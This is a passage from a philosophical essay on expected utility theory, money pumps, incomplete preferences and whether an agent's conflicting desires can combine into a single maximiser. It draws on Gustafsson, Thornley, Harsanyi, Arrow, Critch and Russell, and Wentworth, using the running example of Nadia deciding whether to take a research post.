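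With three outcomes, the single figure of 0.7 settles her preference between any two lotteries, so "Nadia maximises expected utility" is an informative claim about her. But the figure came from her choices, so it can't explain them. Her reason for turning down a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of the half-year would presumably have something to do with her father, while 0.7 only measures how much risk she would accept. The theorem shows that a function exists that fits her preferences, but not that she consults it or wants a higher score on it. Light passing from air into water takes the quickest path between two points without having any goal of saving time.

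### Paying the dean

The theorem gives no reason to satisfy the axioms. Philosophers and economists have tried to supply one with money pumps, which are series of trades that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that leave it worse off by its own standards. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) begins with an academic in 1955 whose dean has three contracts on his desk. She prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, because it is more prestigious and pays only a little less. For the same reason, she prefers the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because it pays so much more. The dean charges $20 a swap. After three swaps, she has the contract she started with and has lost $60.

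She can avoid this if she knows the dean's plan. She can foresee that she would pay for the last swap, from associate back to full professor, so accepting the swap before it would in effect return her to the full professorship. She therefore stops at the assistant professorship, having paid $20 for a contract she prefers to her original one.

Gustafsson therefore uses a different set of offers. In a version with the same contracts, the dean announces three offers in advance, and the dealing ends as soon as she accepts one.

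1. She can pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
2. She can swap it for the associate professorship, free.
3. She can swap it for the assistant professorship, free.

If she refused the first two offers, she would accept the assistant professorship, which she prefers to the full professorship. So when she is offered the associate professorship, she is in effect choosing between the associate and assistant professorships, and she would take the associate. At the start, then, her choice is between the full professorship less $20 and the associate professorship. She prefers the full professorship by more than $20, so she pays, even though she would have kept it for nothing if she had refused all three offers. Her foresight doesn't help, because she correctly predicts that she would not keep refusing.

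Gustafsson thinks it doesn't matter that few people will ever meet such a dean, because whether someone's preferences are rational should not depend on whom she happens to meet. The example also shows how cyclic preferences can stop an agent from carrying out a plan that is open to her. She prefers the plan's result to what she gets, but she can't follow the plan through because at the next step she would want something else. Because she lacks unity of choice, she also lacks unity of execution.

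The theorem requires more than the absence of cycles. Someone who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, may be indifferent within each pair but still prefer three lumps to one. These preferences violate transitivity, although they contain no cycle of strict preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives a further argument against such preferences, which assumes completeness.

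### Options that do not compare

Completeness requires more than that Nadia choose something, because she can choose without having ranked her options. Suppose she stops trusting her figures of 6, 4 and 4, and finds that she has no preference between the post and staying at home. She might be indifferent, as she would be between two pots that each hold $10. If so, a small improvement to one option would settle her choice, just as adding a dollar to one pot would. But she may be no closer to a decision after the institute adds $500 to the salary, in which case she was not indifferent.

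She prefers the better-paid post to the original one. If she had been indifferent between the original post and staying at home, she would therefore prefer the better-paid post to staying. She does not, so she was not indifferent. Decision theorists say that she has a preferential gap between the original post and staying at home. Jean-Paul Sartre described a similar case, in which a young man has to choose between caring for his mother and fighting for his country.

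The small-improvement argument itself assumes that improving one of two equally good options must make it the better one. A person might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and also between the free Austin trip and a Boston trip that costs a dollar, yet prefer the free Boston trip to the one that costs a dollar. This person can compare every pair of trips but violates transitivity. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) derives the exact conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness, and concludes that they need not reveal any problem for rational choice. Another reading of such cases is that the person has an indeterminate ranking. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (Gustafsson, 2016) considers both readings.

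Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. Nadia can therefore have complete preferences without having thought about every pair of lotteries. She has a gap only if she would still not rank two options after comparing them. That seems to happen to people fairly often, and *Choices without preferences* (2025), an article in *Psychological Review*, calls completeness "neither normatively compelling nor psychologically plausible".

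### The way back to a slightly worse post

A gap in Nadia's preferences may leave her open to exploitation. Suppose she has the post, and the institute lets her give it up and stay at home, then lets her change her mind for a fee of $100. She doesn't prefer the post to staying, so she may give it up. She doesn't prefer staying to the post less $100 either, so she may then pay the fee. She would end up with the post less $100, when she could have kept the post without paying.

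Thornley points out that her preferences do not compel her to do this, since she can stop at either step without acting against them. She can also rule it out with a policy of never choosing an option if she has already turned down one she strictly prefers to it. Once she has given up the post, this policy excludes the post less $100, so she stays at home.

Thornley also argues that the policy never makes Nadia act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own later choices. Suppose she turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy excludes B, because she prefers A to B, so she must take C. If she preferred B to C, she would also prefer A to C, and with foresight she would never have turned down A.

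Gustafsson agrees that the simple pump does not force a loss, but he presents another that is meant to force one. Nadia again starts with the post, and the offers end once she accepts one.

1. She can pay $100 and keep the post.
2. She can pay $200 and keep the post.
3. She can stay at home, free.
4. She can stay at home for $100. If she refuses this too, she keeps the post for nothing.

She has no preference at the last offer, so she might accept it. When she is offered the chance to stay at home for nothing, she can therefore see that refusing might lead to her paying $100 for the same thing, and could not lead to anything she prefers. If she is cautious, she accepts. The offer at $200 is then a choice between the post less $200 and staying at home. She has no preference between these, so she might pay. At the start, then, refusing might cost her $200 instead of $100, and again could not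 lead to anything she prefers, so she pays the $100. If she had refused every offer, she would have kept the post for free.

The pump works only if this caution is rationally required, and Gustafsson argues that it is. In the simple case, it is irrational for Nadia to give up the post and then pay $100 to have it back. An irrational sequence of choices must contain an irrational choice. Paying the fee can't be irrational, because by then she can no longer keep the post for free, and she doesn't prefer staying at home to having the post less $100. So giving up the post must be the irrational choice. Whether that choice is rational can't depend on what she does afterwards. She therefore should not give up the post while the offer to buy it back stands, even if she is certain she would refuse it.

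Thornley's policy blocks this argument because it makes paying the fee the wrong choice. Gustafsson had already considered a version of the policy in his book, where he calls it the Conservative Approach to keeping one's plans. In a reply to Thornley, he objects that once the free post has gone, the fact that Nadia could have had it gives her no reason to refuse the post minus $100. The policy therefore conflicts with what he calls decision-tree separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what is still possible. He adds that avoiding money pumps isn't enough to justify the policy, because she could also avoid them by having complete preferences.

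If a policy and a complete ranking both protect Nadia from losses, avoiding losses gives her no reason to acquire the ranking. It is usually foolish to let past options influence a choice, as people do when they honour sunk costs. But those people give up something they now prefer, and Nadia doesn't when she follows the policy. Gustafsson can still insist that she has no reason to follow it, but then she has no reason to break it either. The hardest part of his view to accept is that it would be irrational for her to give up the post when she knows she won't buy it back.

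Gustafsson asks whether reason requires complete preferences, while Thornley asks whether capable artificial agents will have them. Gaps in Nadia's preferences need not make her choices undo one another, which is what matters for unity. She can get unity of execution by remembering what she has turned down and acting accordingly, much as Bratman's planners get it by not reopening settled matters.

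Thornley's title refers to AI researchers' frequent claim that there are "coherence theorems" showing that any agent that does not act like an expected-utility maximiser is liable to choose something worse than it could have had. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not involve losses. Dutch book arguments do, but they concern an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem, which concerns rules for acting on observations, assumes complete and transitive preferences. A critic in the discussion under Thornley's essay offered a short proof that an agent which no series of trades can exploit must avoid cycles. The proof presupposes completeness, because its agent names a price for every possible switch. Thornley replied that avoiding cycles is in any case weaker than maximising expected utility. The critic agreed that no theorem fits Thornley's definition but thought the definition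 odd. They disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or had only left an assumption unstated.

### More than one utility function

Nadia's preferences have gaps, but they are still orderly enough for a set of utility functions to represent them. One function might score her options by what they do for her research, and another by what they do for her life at home.

| Option | Research | Home |
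|---|---|---|
| The post | 10 | 2 |
| The post less $100 | 9 | 1 |
| Staying at home | 4 | 8 |

She prefers one option to another if both functions score it higher, so she prefers the post to the post less $100. Neither version of the post beats staying on both scores, and staying doesn't beat either version on both, so she has a gap in both cases. In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a general result of this kind. It covers any agent whose preferences satisfy independence, transitivity and a suitable form of continuity, even if those preferences are incomplete. For each such agent, there is a set of utility functions such that the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when every function in the set gives X at least as high an expected value.

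Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that, under similar conditions, a single function can respect all of an agent's strict preferences. If Nadia adds her two scores, the post gets 12, the post less $100 gets 10 and staying at home gets 12. The total correctly puts the post above the post less $100. But it also puts staying at home above the post less $100, and Nadia has no such preference. Somebody who saw only the total would wrongly think she had decided between those two options.

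Aumann gives his own example of a gap. A person prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea if coffee is very likely, and prefers the lottery if coffee is very unlikely. Between these cases there may be a range of probabilities in which she has no preference, rather than an exact probability at which she is indifferent. The method that gave staying at home a utility of 0.7 would then fail for her, because it requires a single probability.

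The mathematics does not imply that each function in the set belongs to a different part of Nadia. A single person can judge her options by two standards and have no rate for trading one off against the other.

Gaps in a person's preferences are also hard to recognise from her choices. If the institute asks Nadia every spring to choose between the post and staying at home, with no history of earlier refusals, she might stay one year and go the next. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a person who has to choose between options she can't compare may reverse herself, and so will look less than fully rational to a machine that learns her preferences from her choices. The machine would interpret her reversals as mistakes about a ranking that she doesn't have.

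### A utility function for any behaviour

So far an outcome has been something like "the post" or "staying at home". But outcomes can also be whole histories, complete records of everything an agent does and everything that happens to it. Any behaviour whatever then maximises some utility function. Take an agent that has a definite action for every situation it might face, and define u as follows:

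- u(h) = 1 if every action in the history h is the one the agent would take at that point
- u(h) = 0 otherwise

The agent guarantees itself the maximum score of 1 by acting as it does. This works for a chess champion, for a man who only twitches, and for the professor who pays the dean $60. In the professor's case, the history in which she pays three times gets a utility of 1. For an agent that acts at random, the function can give every history the same number. On this reading, choices can't contradict one another, because no two choices are ever between the same options.

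"This agent maximises utility" therefore has content only if there is a limit on what counts as a different outcome. In an example from John Broome, a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he would feel like a coward if he turned it down. These preferences form a cycle unless "home when I could have gone to Rome" and "home when I could have gone climbing" are different outcomes. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same if rationality requires the man to be indifferent between them. It may be rational for him to care about being a coward, but not about the mere fact that a certain alternative was available.

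People can sometimes reasonably care about how an outcome came about. The economist Mark Machina describes a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to one of them. Once the coin favours Abigail, the mother is no longer indifferent and prefers to give Abigail the treat. Gustafsson accepts that this preference can be rational, because Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly. But he denies that people can rationally care, for its own sake, about sticking to a plan or about not having been money-pumped.

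This limit gives the axioms force, but it relies on a view about what is reasonable to want. When the quartet disbands and Nadia turns down the post because she had planned to stay, Gustafsson would call her irrational unless she had some further reason. Bratman might well disagree. Whether her choices are consistent then depends on which of them is right about plans, which no theorem can settle.

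A more empirical limit is to fix the outcomes and their utilities first, then see what the agent does when circumstances change. Levine considers a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Whenever the temperature drops, the thermostat turns the air conditioner up, and the room gets colder still. The thermostat can be described as maximising the time the room spends at 20 degrees only while somebody else keeps the wiring right. A person who wanted a warm room would notice the cold and switch the air conditioner off.

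Even with the outcomes fixed, an observer cannot tell from choices alone what an agent wants. If Nadia declines the post, she may care more about home, or she may want the post badly but believe that the institute is about to withdraw it. Levine notes that the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs. An observer needs to know something about either her beliefs or her aims to infer the other from her behaviour.

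### A state of mind or a summary

Even if a function fits Nadia's choices within sensible limits, whether it describes anything in her depends on how one reads decision theory. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2016) distinguishes a mentalistic reading, on which utilities are psychologically real, from a behaviouristic one, on which they merely represent an agent's preferences. Philosophers usually favour the mentalistic reading and economists the behaviouristic one. Okasha argues that the mentalistic reading is better for describing how people behave, but that the behaviouristic reading is indispensable for saying how they ought to choose.

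The more cautious Nadia shows why someone might agree with the second half of this. She takes the post even if staying at home offers more expected satisfaction, but she breaks none of the four axioms, so she isn't irrational by their standard. The axioms support a norm of maximising expected utility only if "utility" means whatever function fits her preferences.

Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the mentalistic reading for economics as a science of how people actually behave. They compare preferences and beliefs to electrons, which physicists cannot observe directly but have good reason to regard as real. In the later published version, they also reject the more radical idea that economists should explain behaviour by processes in the brain. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues instead that even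 someone who wants to explain choices by ordinary beliefs and desires should treat preferences in decision theory as patterns of choice.

If utility only summarises choices, a single utility function describes Nadia's unity of choice but is no evidence of anything in her that holds her choices together. If utility is psychologically real, a single function would mean that something in her mind orders all her options and guides her choices among them. This is a more substantial kind of unity, and it needs better evidence than consistent choices, because different mental processes can produce the same choices.

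Consistent choices need not come from one mind. Twenty clerks who follow the same price list will never contradict one another, and a customer who dealt with them only by post could describe all their decisions with one function, even though the clerks are separate people.

### The consistent addict

An addict who always puts the drug first can have unity of choice without unity of authorship, even if he satisfies all four axioms. Suppose Daniel, who is addicted to heroin, does satisfy them. He assigns heroin a utility of 1, a night of withdrawal 0, and an evening with his daughter 0.3. He will give up the evening for a gamble between heroin and withdrawal if the chance of heroin is above 30 per cent, and keep the evening if the chance is lower. No one could take money from him through a series of swaps. Yet Daniel thinks he should see his daughter, and he watches with dismay as he goes to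 his dealer instead.

Daniel's neighbour makes exactly the same choices but has thought about his life and is content with it. The same utility function fits both men. The neighbour is what Frankfurt called a willing addict, and he seems to be the author of what he does, whereas Daniel acts on a craving he does not endorse.

A defender of the utility function might reply that the men would choose differently if they had more options. If both were offered a pill that ends the craving, Daniel would take it. Reluctant addicts often would, and that is good evidence about what they want. But a craving may also govern what an addict does about pills and clinics. Daniel might throw the pill away, think he was wrong to do so, and be as consistent about pills as he is about everything else. The men would then differ only in what they think and feel about their choices.

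A mentalist, who takes a preference to be a person's overall judgement of which option is better, has a stronger reply. On this view, Daniel prefers the evening with his daughter, so the utility function that fits his conduct does not represent his preferences. The mentalist can therefore explain what is wrong with Daniel, but must concede that his choices could not have shown it. His consistent choices are then no evidence that he is acting on his preferences, whereas on the behaviouristic reading he maximises his utility and still lacks authorship.

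### Deciding without a ranking

If Nadia does not rank the post and staying at home against each other, even as equals, she has no complete ranking for her choices to fit. She may still think it over for a month, decide to stay, tell the institute, and keep to her decision without believing that the post would have been worse. Nobody else made the decision, and it did not result from a craving, so if she stands by it, it seems to be her own.

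But if Nadia didn't prefer staying at home, her decision may have been no more than a coin toss. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish choosing from picking, which is what people do when they take one of two identical tins from a shelf. They hold that people who have no preference can only pick. If that is right, Nadia picked her year at home as she might pick a tin, and the decision seems unlikely to express who she is.

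The comparison with the tins is misleading. The tin Nadia takes gives her everything the other would have. If she stays at home for her father's sake, she gives up a year of research, and her good reasons for each option don't settle which is better. She can truthfully explain why she stayed, even though she could have explained going equally well. She also has to act on the decision by turning down conflicting work and making the year at home a good one. Her authorship of the choice seems to come from this, and a ranking that put staying first would not have provided it.

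Neither complete nor incomplete preferences guarantee authorship. Nadia might fail to compare the two lives because she can't bear to think about them, and then go along with whoever calls last. Her choices could look the same as if she had authored them. To tell the two cases apart, an observer would have to know how she decided, which neither one utility function nor a set of them records.

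## When do conflicting parts add up to one maximiser?

We can use one utility function to describe how good Nadia thinks her options are for her research, and another for her life at home, without assuming that she has two parts. But many writers have modelled a person as a group. Plato compared the soul to a city, and the economists Jackson and Yariv (2012), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, list "multiple motives within an agent" alongside committees, firms and households as groups that make decisions collectively. If we treat Nadia's desires as voters, we can ask when they would together behave like one maximiser.

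### A vote among three criteria

Suppose the institute offers Nadia a full year or half a year, and she ranks her options by three criteria. The full year is best for her research. The half-year is best for her father, because her sister could live with him for six months but not longer, and he would enjoy the company. The quartet wants Nadia to stay, but could replace her more easily for a whole season than for half of one.

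| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | full year | half-year | stay |
| Father | half-year | stay | full year |
| Quartet | stay | full year | half-year |

If each criterion has one vote, the full year beats the half-year, the half-year beats staying, and staying beats the full year, each by two to one. Each criterion's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences are circular. If Nadia followed the majority, she would be as easy to exploit as the professor who paid the dean for her own contract.

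Some people may really choose in this way. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. Partner X was very intelligent, plain and well off. Partner Y was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. Partner Z was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. X beats Y on two of the three criteria, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. Seventeen students' choices formed this cycle, and so did the majority choices of the whole group, which preferred X to Y by 39 to 23, Y to Z by 57 to 5, and Z to X by 33 to 29.

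May concluded that in many economic situations utility theory cannot represent people's preferences even approximately. The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Given the totals for each pair, about 19 students would have made this cycle of choices if each student's three answers had been unrelated. Students who couldn't make up their minds about X might therefore account for most of the cycles.

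Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, tried to exclude this kind of explanation. They designed sets of lotteries in which each lottery is likely to pay more than the next, and the last is likely to pay more than the first. For example, suppose three lotteries each have three equally likely prizes. A pays 2, 4 or 9, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7. All three pay 5 on average, but A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations, B pays more than C in five, and C pays more than A in five. Someone who always picks the lottery that is more likely to pay more will choose in a cycle, taking A over B, B over C, and C over A. Butler and Pogrebna found that cycles could be the most common pattern of choice, even after they allowed for people wavering between consistent rankings.

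### Arrow's theorem inside one person

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. He considered rules that combine the rankings of a finite group of at least two voters, over three or more options, into one complete and transitive ranking. He set four conditions for such a rule.

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of rankings that the voters might have.
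- Unanimity: if every voter strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No dictator: there is no voter whose strict preferences the group always adopts.

No rule meets all four. Inside one person, a dictator would be a criterion that always prevails, which is close to what Rawls called a dominant end. Christian List's *Intradimensional Single-Peakedness and the Multidimensional Arrow Problem* extends the theorem to groups whose members each judge the options on several dimensions. In that setting, one dimension, as well as one person, may come to dominate the decision.

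Gregory Kavka argued in 1991 that choosing for oneself is not much easier in principle than choosing for a group, at least for people with several standards. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause had made a similar point in 1986, in an essay on Goethe's Faust, who complains of having two souls. They thought economists should not assume that a many-sided person has a single ranking of options.

Susan Hurley had already argued in 1985 that the first of Arrow's conditions makes little sense for criteria. A voter can change her mind about a candidate who has not changed, but how well the full year serves Nadia's father depends on what would happen to him during it, so that criterion could rank the full year first only if the facts were different. Arrow's proof compares what the rule does across many combinations of rankings, most of which could never arise for Nadia's actual options. Other versions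 of the theorem use only one combination, but they require her to decide the same way whenever the same criteria are on each side. Hurley rejected this requirement too. When one option is better for research and another for her father's comfort, Nadia may reasonably put her father first if he would be alone for a year, and research first if he would merely have to change his dentist.

The independence condition is also doubtful. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, calls it "an unfortunate idea" and blames the influence of logical positivism, which dismissed claims nobody could test by observation, on economics. Many economists influenced by it refused to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. Arrow's rule also uses only the order in which each voter ranks the options. Nadia, however, seems to know that the full year would help her research a great deal and inconvenience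 the quartet only slightly. If she can put such differences on one scale, she can give each option a total, and totals can't form a cycle. To do this, she must be able to compare gaps in one ranking with gaps in another, since Sen showed in 1970 that measuring the gaps within each ranking is not enough. She can probably make this comparison better for her own desires than an economist can for two strangers, but it still depends on how she measures a desire's strength.

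### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that the whole maximises a weighted sum of the parts' utilities under three assumptions. Each part satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, the whole does too, and the whole respects unanimity. In particular, if every part is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the whole.

Suppose Nadia has a career part and a family part. Option X gives them utilities of 10 and 0, and option Y gives them 4 and 5. To see how the proof works, add option Z, which gives them 0 and 10, and option O, which gives them both 0.

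1. Take a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of X, a 50 per cent chance of Z and a 10 per cent chance of O. It gives the career part an expected 0.4 × 10 = 4 and the family part an expected 0.5 × 10 = 5.
2. These are exactly the utilities of Y, so both parts are indifferent between Y and the lottery, and the whole must be indifferent too.
3. The whole maximises expected utility. If we write U for its utility function and set U(O) at 0, then U(Y) = 0.4 × U(X) + 0.5 × U(Z).
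4. Let a be U(X) divided by 10, and b be U(Z) divided by 10. Then U(Y) = 4a + 5b, which is a weighted sum of the parts' utilities.

The same reasoning applies to every other option, though some comparisons need lotteries on both sides. Unanimity also rules out negative weights, because a whole that gave one part a negative weight would oppose a change that benefited that part and left the others equally well off. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) proves versions of the result for preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked.

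Nadia's first sum, of 4 and 4 against 6, needed a true zero. Harsanyi's sum does not, because every part scores every option, and raising all of one part's scores by the same amount leaves the order of the totals unchanged. The weights come from the preferences of the whole, not from the theorem, and they change if we rescale a part's utilities. For example, if we double the family part's numbers and halve its weight, we describe the same preferences.

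*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) refers to "enormous discussions" of the theorem's ethical meaning. Harsanyi took the theorem as support for utilitarianism. Sen objected that the numbers may represent only preferences, so their sum need not be a sum of anyone's welfare. If he is right, the theorem does not show that Nadia is maximising satisfaction.

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the whole satisfies the axioms, so it also does not show that conflicting parts will produce a single maximiser. A person who lets three criteria vote does not meet that assumption. The theorem establishes what a consistent whole must maximise if it respects unanimity, but Nadia's choices must already be unified before it applies to her.

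### The part that gets nothing

If both weights are 1, X scores 10 and Y scores 4 + 5 = 9, so the whole chooses X and the family part gets nothing. Two people bargaining would be unlikely to agree to that. In 1950 John Nash proposed that rational bargainers choose the option with the greatest product of gains, measured from what each would get if they failed to agree. If both would get 0, X scores 10 × 0 = 0 and Y scores 4 × 5 = 20, so they choose Y. *Implicit Intransitivity Under Majority Rule with Mixed Motions* gives examples in which a consistent majority ranking becomes cyclic once the group can also vote for lotteries, then considers the product of utilities as a rule that a group might agree on.

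The product has one clear advantage, which is that doubling the family part's utilities doubles both products and so leaves the choice of Y unchanged. The same doubling would reverse a choice based on the sums, which would become 10 for X and 14 for Y. But someone who follows the product does not maximise expected utility. X and Z each have a product of 0, while tossing a coin between them gives each part an expected 5, for a product of 25. Preferring the toss to both of its possible results breaks the independence axiom. The toss is also hard to carry out, because if the coin lands on X, another toss still has a higher product than X, so Nadia would want to toss again.

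Whether the family part can complain about getting nothing depends on what it is. If it is Nadia's desire to look after her father, choosing X doesn't leave anyone else with nothing. She loses time with him and gains time for research. The desire is still hers, and she may regret the loss, but she hasn't treated any part of herself unfairly.

Plato's miser differs because his neglected appetites break out whenever it is safe. If a desire can disrupt Nadia's plans like this, she has a practical reason to satisfy it partly, much as bargainers have to offer each other more than they would get by walking away. Losing out in one decision hardly shows that a desire is no longer part of her. But if her concern for her father went wholly unsatisfied for twenty years, and she kept it down only by avoiding his calls, she would be much harder to describe as unified.

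### Two people with one objective

Suppose Nadia and her sister ask a solicitor to manage their father's affairs by maximising 0.6 times Nadia's utility plus 0.4 times her sister's. If the solicitor follows the instruction, every decision fits one utility function, and no sequence of offers can exploit the arrangement. But the sisters are still two separate agents. Each would raise her own weight if she could and has a reason to exaggerate what she wants when the solicitor asks. Nadia cannot enjoy what her sister gets, and a larger gain for Nadia does not compensate her sister for a loss.

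Rawls raised a similar objection to Harsanyi's use of the sum for society. He wrote that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons", because it applies to a whole society a way of choosing that suits one person. If he is right, having a single weighted objective can't be what makes someone one person, since a society could have one too.

The solicitor's decisions may still count as joint acts of the two sisters, because both authorised the arrangement. A thief who took over their accounts and used the same weights would make the same decisions, but those would not be the sisters' acts. So although the weighted sum unifies the pair's choices, any joint authorship comes from the sisters' agreement.

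### When the parts disagree about the facts

In Harsanyi's theorem, the parts want different things but agree on how likely each outcome is. In 1995 Philippe Mongin proved that if they also disagree about probabilities, in general no expected-utility maximiser can respect their unanimous preferences unless one part dictates the maximiser's preferences.

Critch and Russell (2017) give a simple example in *Servant of Many Masters*. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each assigns a utility of 30 to a whole cake, 20 to half and 0 to none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. They could bet on the colour, with Alice getting the whole cake if it is red and Bob getting it if it is green. Given their own beliefs, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the bet, so both prefer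 it to an even split, which would give them 20 each.

Suppose the robot has its own beliefs and weights Alice and Bob equally. Whatever probability it assigns to red, the bet gives one of them a whole cake and the other nothing, for a total of 30. Sharing gives a total of 40, so the robot shares the cake even though both owners prefer the bet.

Other fixed weights do not help. Suppose the robot puts a weight of r on Alice's utility and 1 − r on Bob's, and chooses after it has seen the cake. Whatever the cake's colour, the robot gives it all to Bob if r is below one third, gives it all to Alice if r is above two thirds, and shares it between them if r is in between. If r is exactly one third or two thirds, the robot can use the colour to break a tie, but Critch and Russell show that this still leaves one owner expecting less than 27.

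Mongin later called agreement of this kind spurious. Alice and Bob support the same policy only because they disagree about the facts, so perhaps the whole need not respect their agreement. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations* follows Mongin's suggestion to combine opinions before preferences. If Alice and Bob first settled on a 50 per cent chance of red, each would expect only 15 from the bet, and both would prefer to share.

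Letting people suspend judgement where they are unsure does not by itself avoid the problem. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) allows people to have a range of probabilities instead of exact ones. Besides unanimity, it requires that the group rank one option at least as high as another only if some member does. Under both conditions, the group can respect everyone's preferences only if all the members share a single exact set of probabilities. If they share a range instead, one member has to dictate the group's tastes and beliefs.

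Critch and Russell keep unanimity and give up fixed weights. Their robot multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that owner had assigned to what the robot has now observed. If the weights start at 0.5 each and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has nine tenths of the total weight, which is above the two-thirds threshold, so she gets the whole cake. Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal (no other policy is better for one owner without being worse for another) exactly when it shifts the weights this way from some starting values. When the owners have the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, and the result reduces to Harsanyi's.

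The proof treats the two owners' conflict as a single decision problem, in which an imaginary weighted coin settles at the outset whether Alice's beliefs and utilities or Bob's correctly describe the world. The robot cannot see how the coin landed, but each observation is evidence about it. The Pareto-optimal policies are those that maximise expected utility in this gamble. So the robot can still be described as a single maximiser, but it maximises expected utility in a gamble that neither owner believes in. Both accept the policy beforehand because each expects to be the better predictor. When the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing and would like to withdraw. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts work only if the parties uphold them after the implicit bets are settled.

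The rule does not describe very well how one person learns from experience. Suppose the part of Nadia that wants the post is also confident that the research will succeed, and her first month there goes badly. Under the rule, her desire to do research should lose weight to her concern for her father, much as a partner in a joint venture loses influence after making bad forecasts. Normally we would expect her to become less confident about the research while caring about it as much as before.

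### A committee with vetoes

In *Why Subagents?*, the AI researcher John Wentworth proposes that a committee of utility maximisers is often a better model of an agent than a single maximiser. The committee's members are subagents, parts of the agent that we model as having their own preferences. Each subagent can veto any change that lowers its own utility.

Suppose one subagent cares only about Nadia's research and prefers the post, while another cares only about her home life and prefers staying. Each can veto a change, so the research subagent stops her from giving up the post if she has it, and the home subagent stops her from taking it if she is at home. She therefore keeps whichever she has, and never pays for a series of swaps that returns her to where she started.

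Wentworth observes that any preferences without cycles match those of some committee of this kind, and that a finite committee is enough if there are finitely many options. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences, which is two in Nadia's case. The model also covers agents whose preferences depend on how they reached their present position. Wentworth's main example is a financial market. Traders reject deals that make them worse off, so no outsider can drain money from the market with a series of trades, but which trades they accept depends on how wealth has come to be distributed among them. Wentworth conjectures that human behaviour resembles the choices of such a committee more than those of a single maximiser.

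Nadia can behave like a committee without having one inside her, just as an agent can behave as if it maximised a single utility function without having one inside it. She might stay where she is because she knows too little to compare the options, or because she dislikes moving. A market does have separate traders, but we know this from looking at the market, not from the order dimension of its preferences.

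Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell withdrew part of the original argument. They credited Nate Soares with the objection that a committee whose members have vetoes can miss changes that would benefit all of them. Their example involves two people, John and David, who share a pizza.

| Pizza | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
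| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Suppose that on 50 evenings John and David have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on another 50 they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. John vetoes every swap to anchovy and David vetoes every swap to pepperoni, so John gets 50 × 2 + 50 × 1 = 150 and David gets 50 × 1 + 50 × 3 = 200. If both sign a contract giving up these vetoes, they eat anchovy on the first 50 evenings and pepperoni on the other 50. John then gets 50 × 1 + 50 × 3 = 200 and David gets 50 × 3 + 50 × 2 = 250. The pair now acts on a complete ranking, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third.

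If one kind of offer is more common than the other, a simple exchange of vetoes might harm one member. The members can instead use a lottery to decide who gives up a veto, with the odds set so that they expect to eat anchovy as often as before. The only expected change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom, which both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that committees with incomplete preferences of this kind have an incentive to complete them, and so to become a single maximiser.

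John and David have an incentive to sign the contract only if they expect similar offers, trust each other to keep it, and face enough decisions for gains on some evenings to make up for losses on others. Nadia may have to choose only once between a year abroad and what could be her father's last year at home. An agent that can foresee its offers can also protect itself without completing its preferences, by following Thornley's policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that cannot foresee them will not know which contract to sign. So the pressure to complete preferences comes mostly from outside, when a designer or a process such as evolution shapes a short-sighted agent before it faces the offers.

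Even where the contract works, John and David are still two people. When they have mushroom, John would rather keep it but has to accept anchovy because he promised to. Nadia's desires can't make promises to each other. If she follows a comparable policy, it is because she herself has adopted it, as Bratman's planners do.

### Parts that gain by combining

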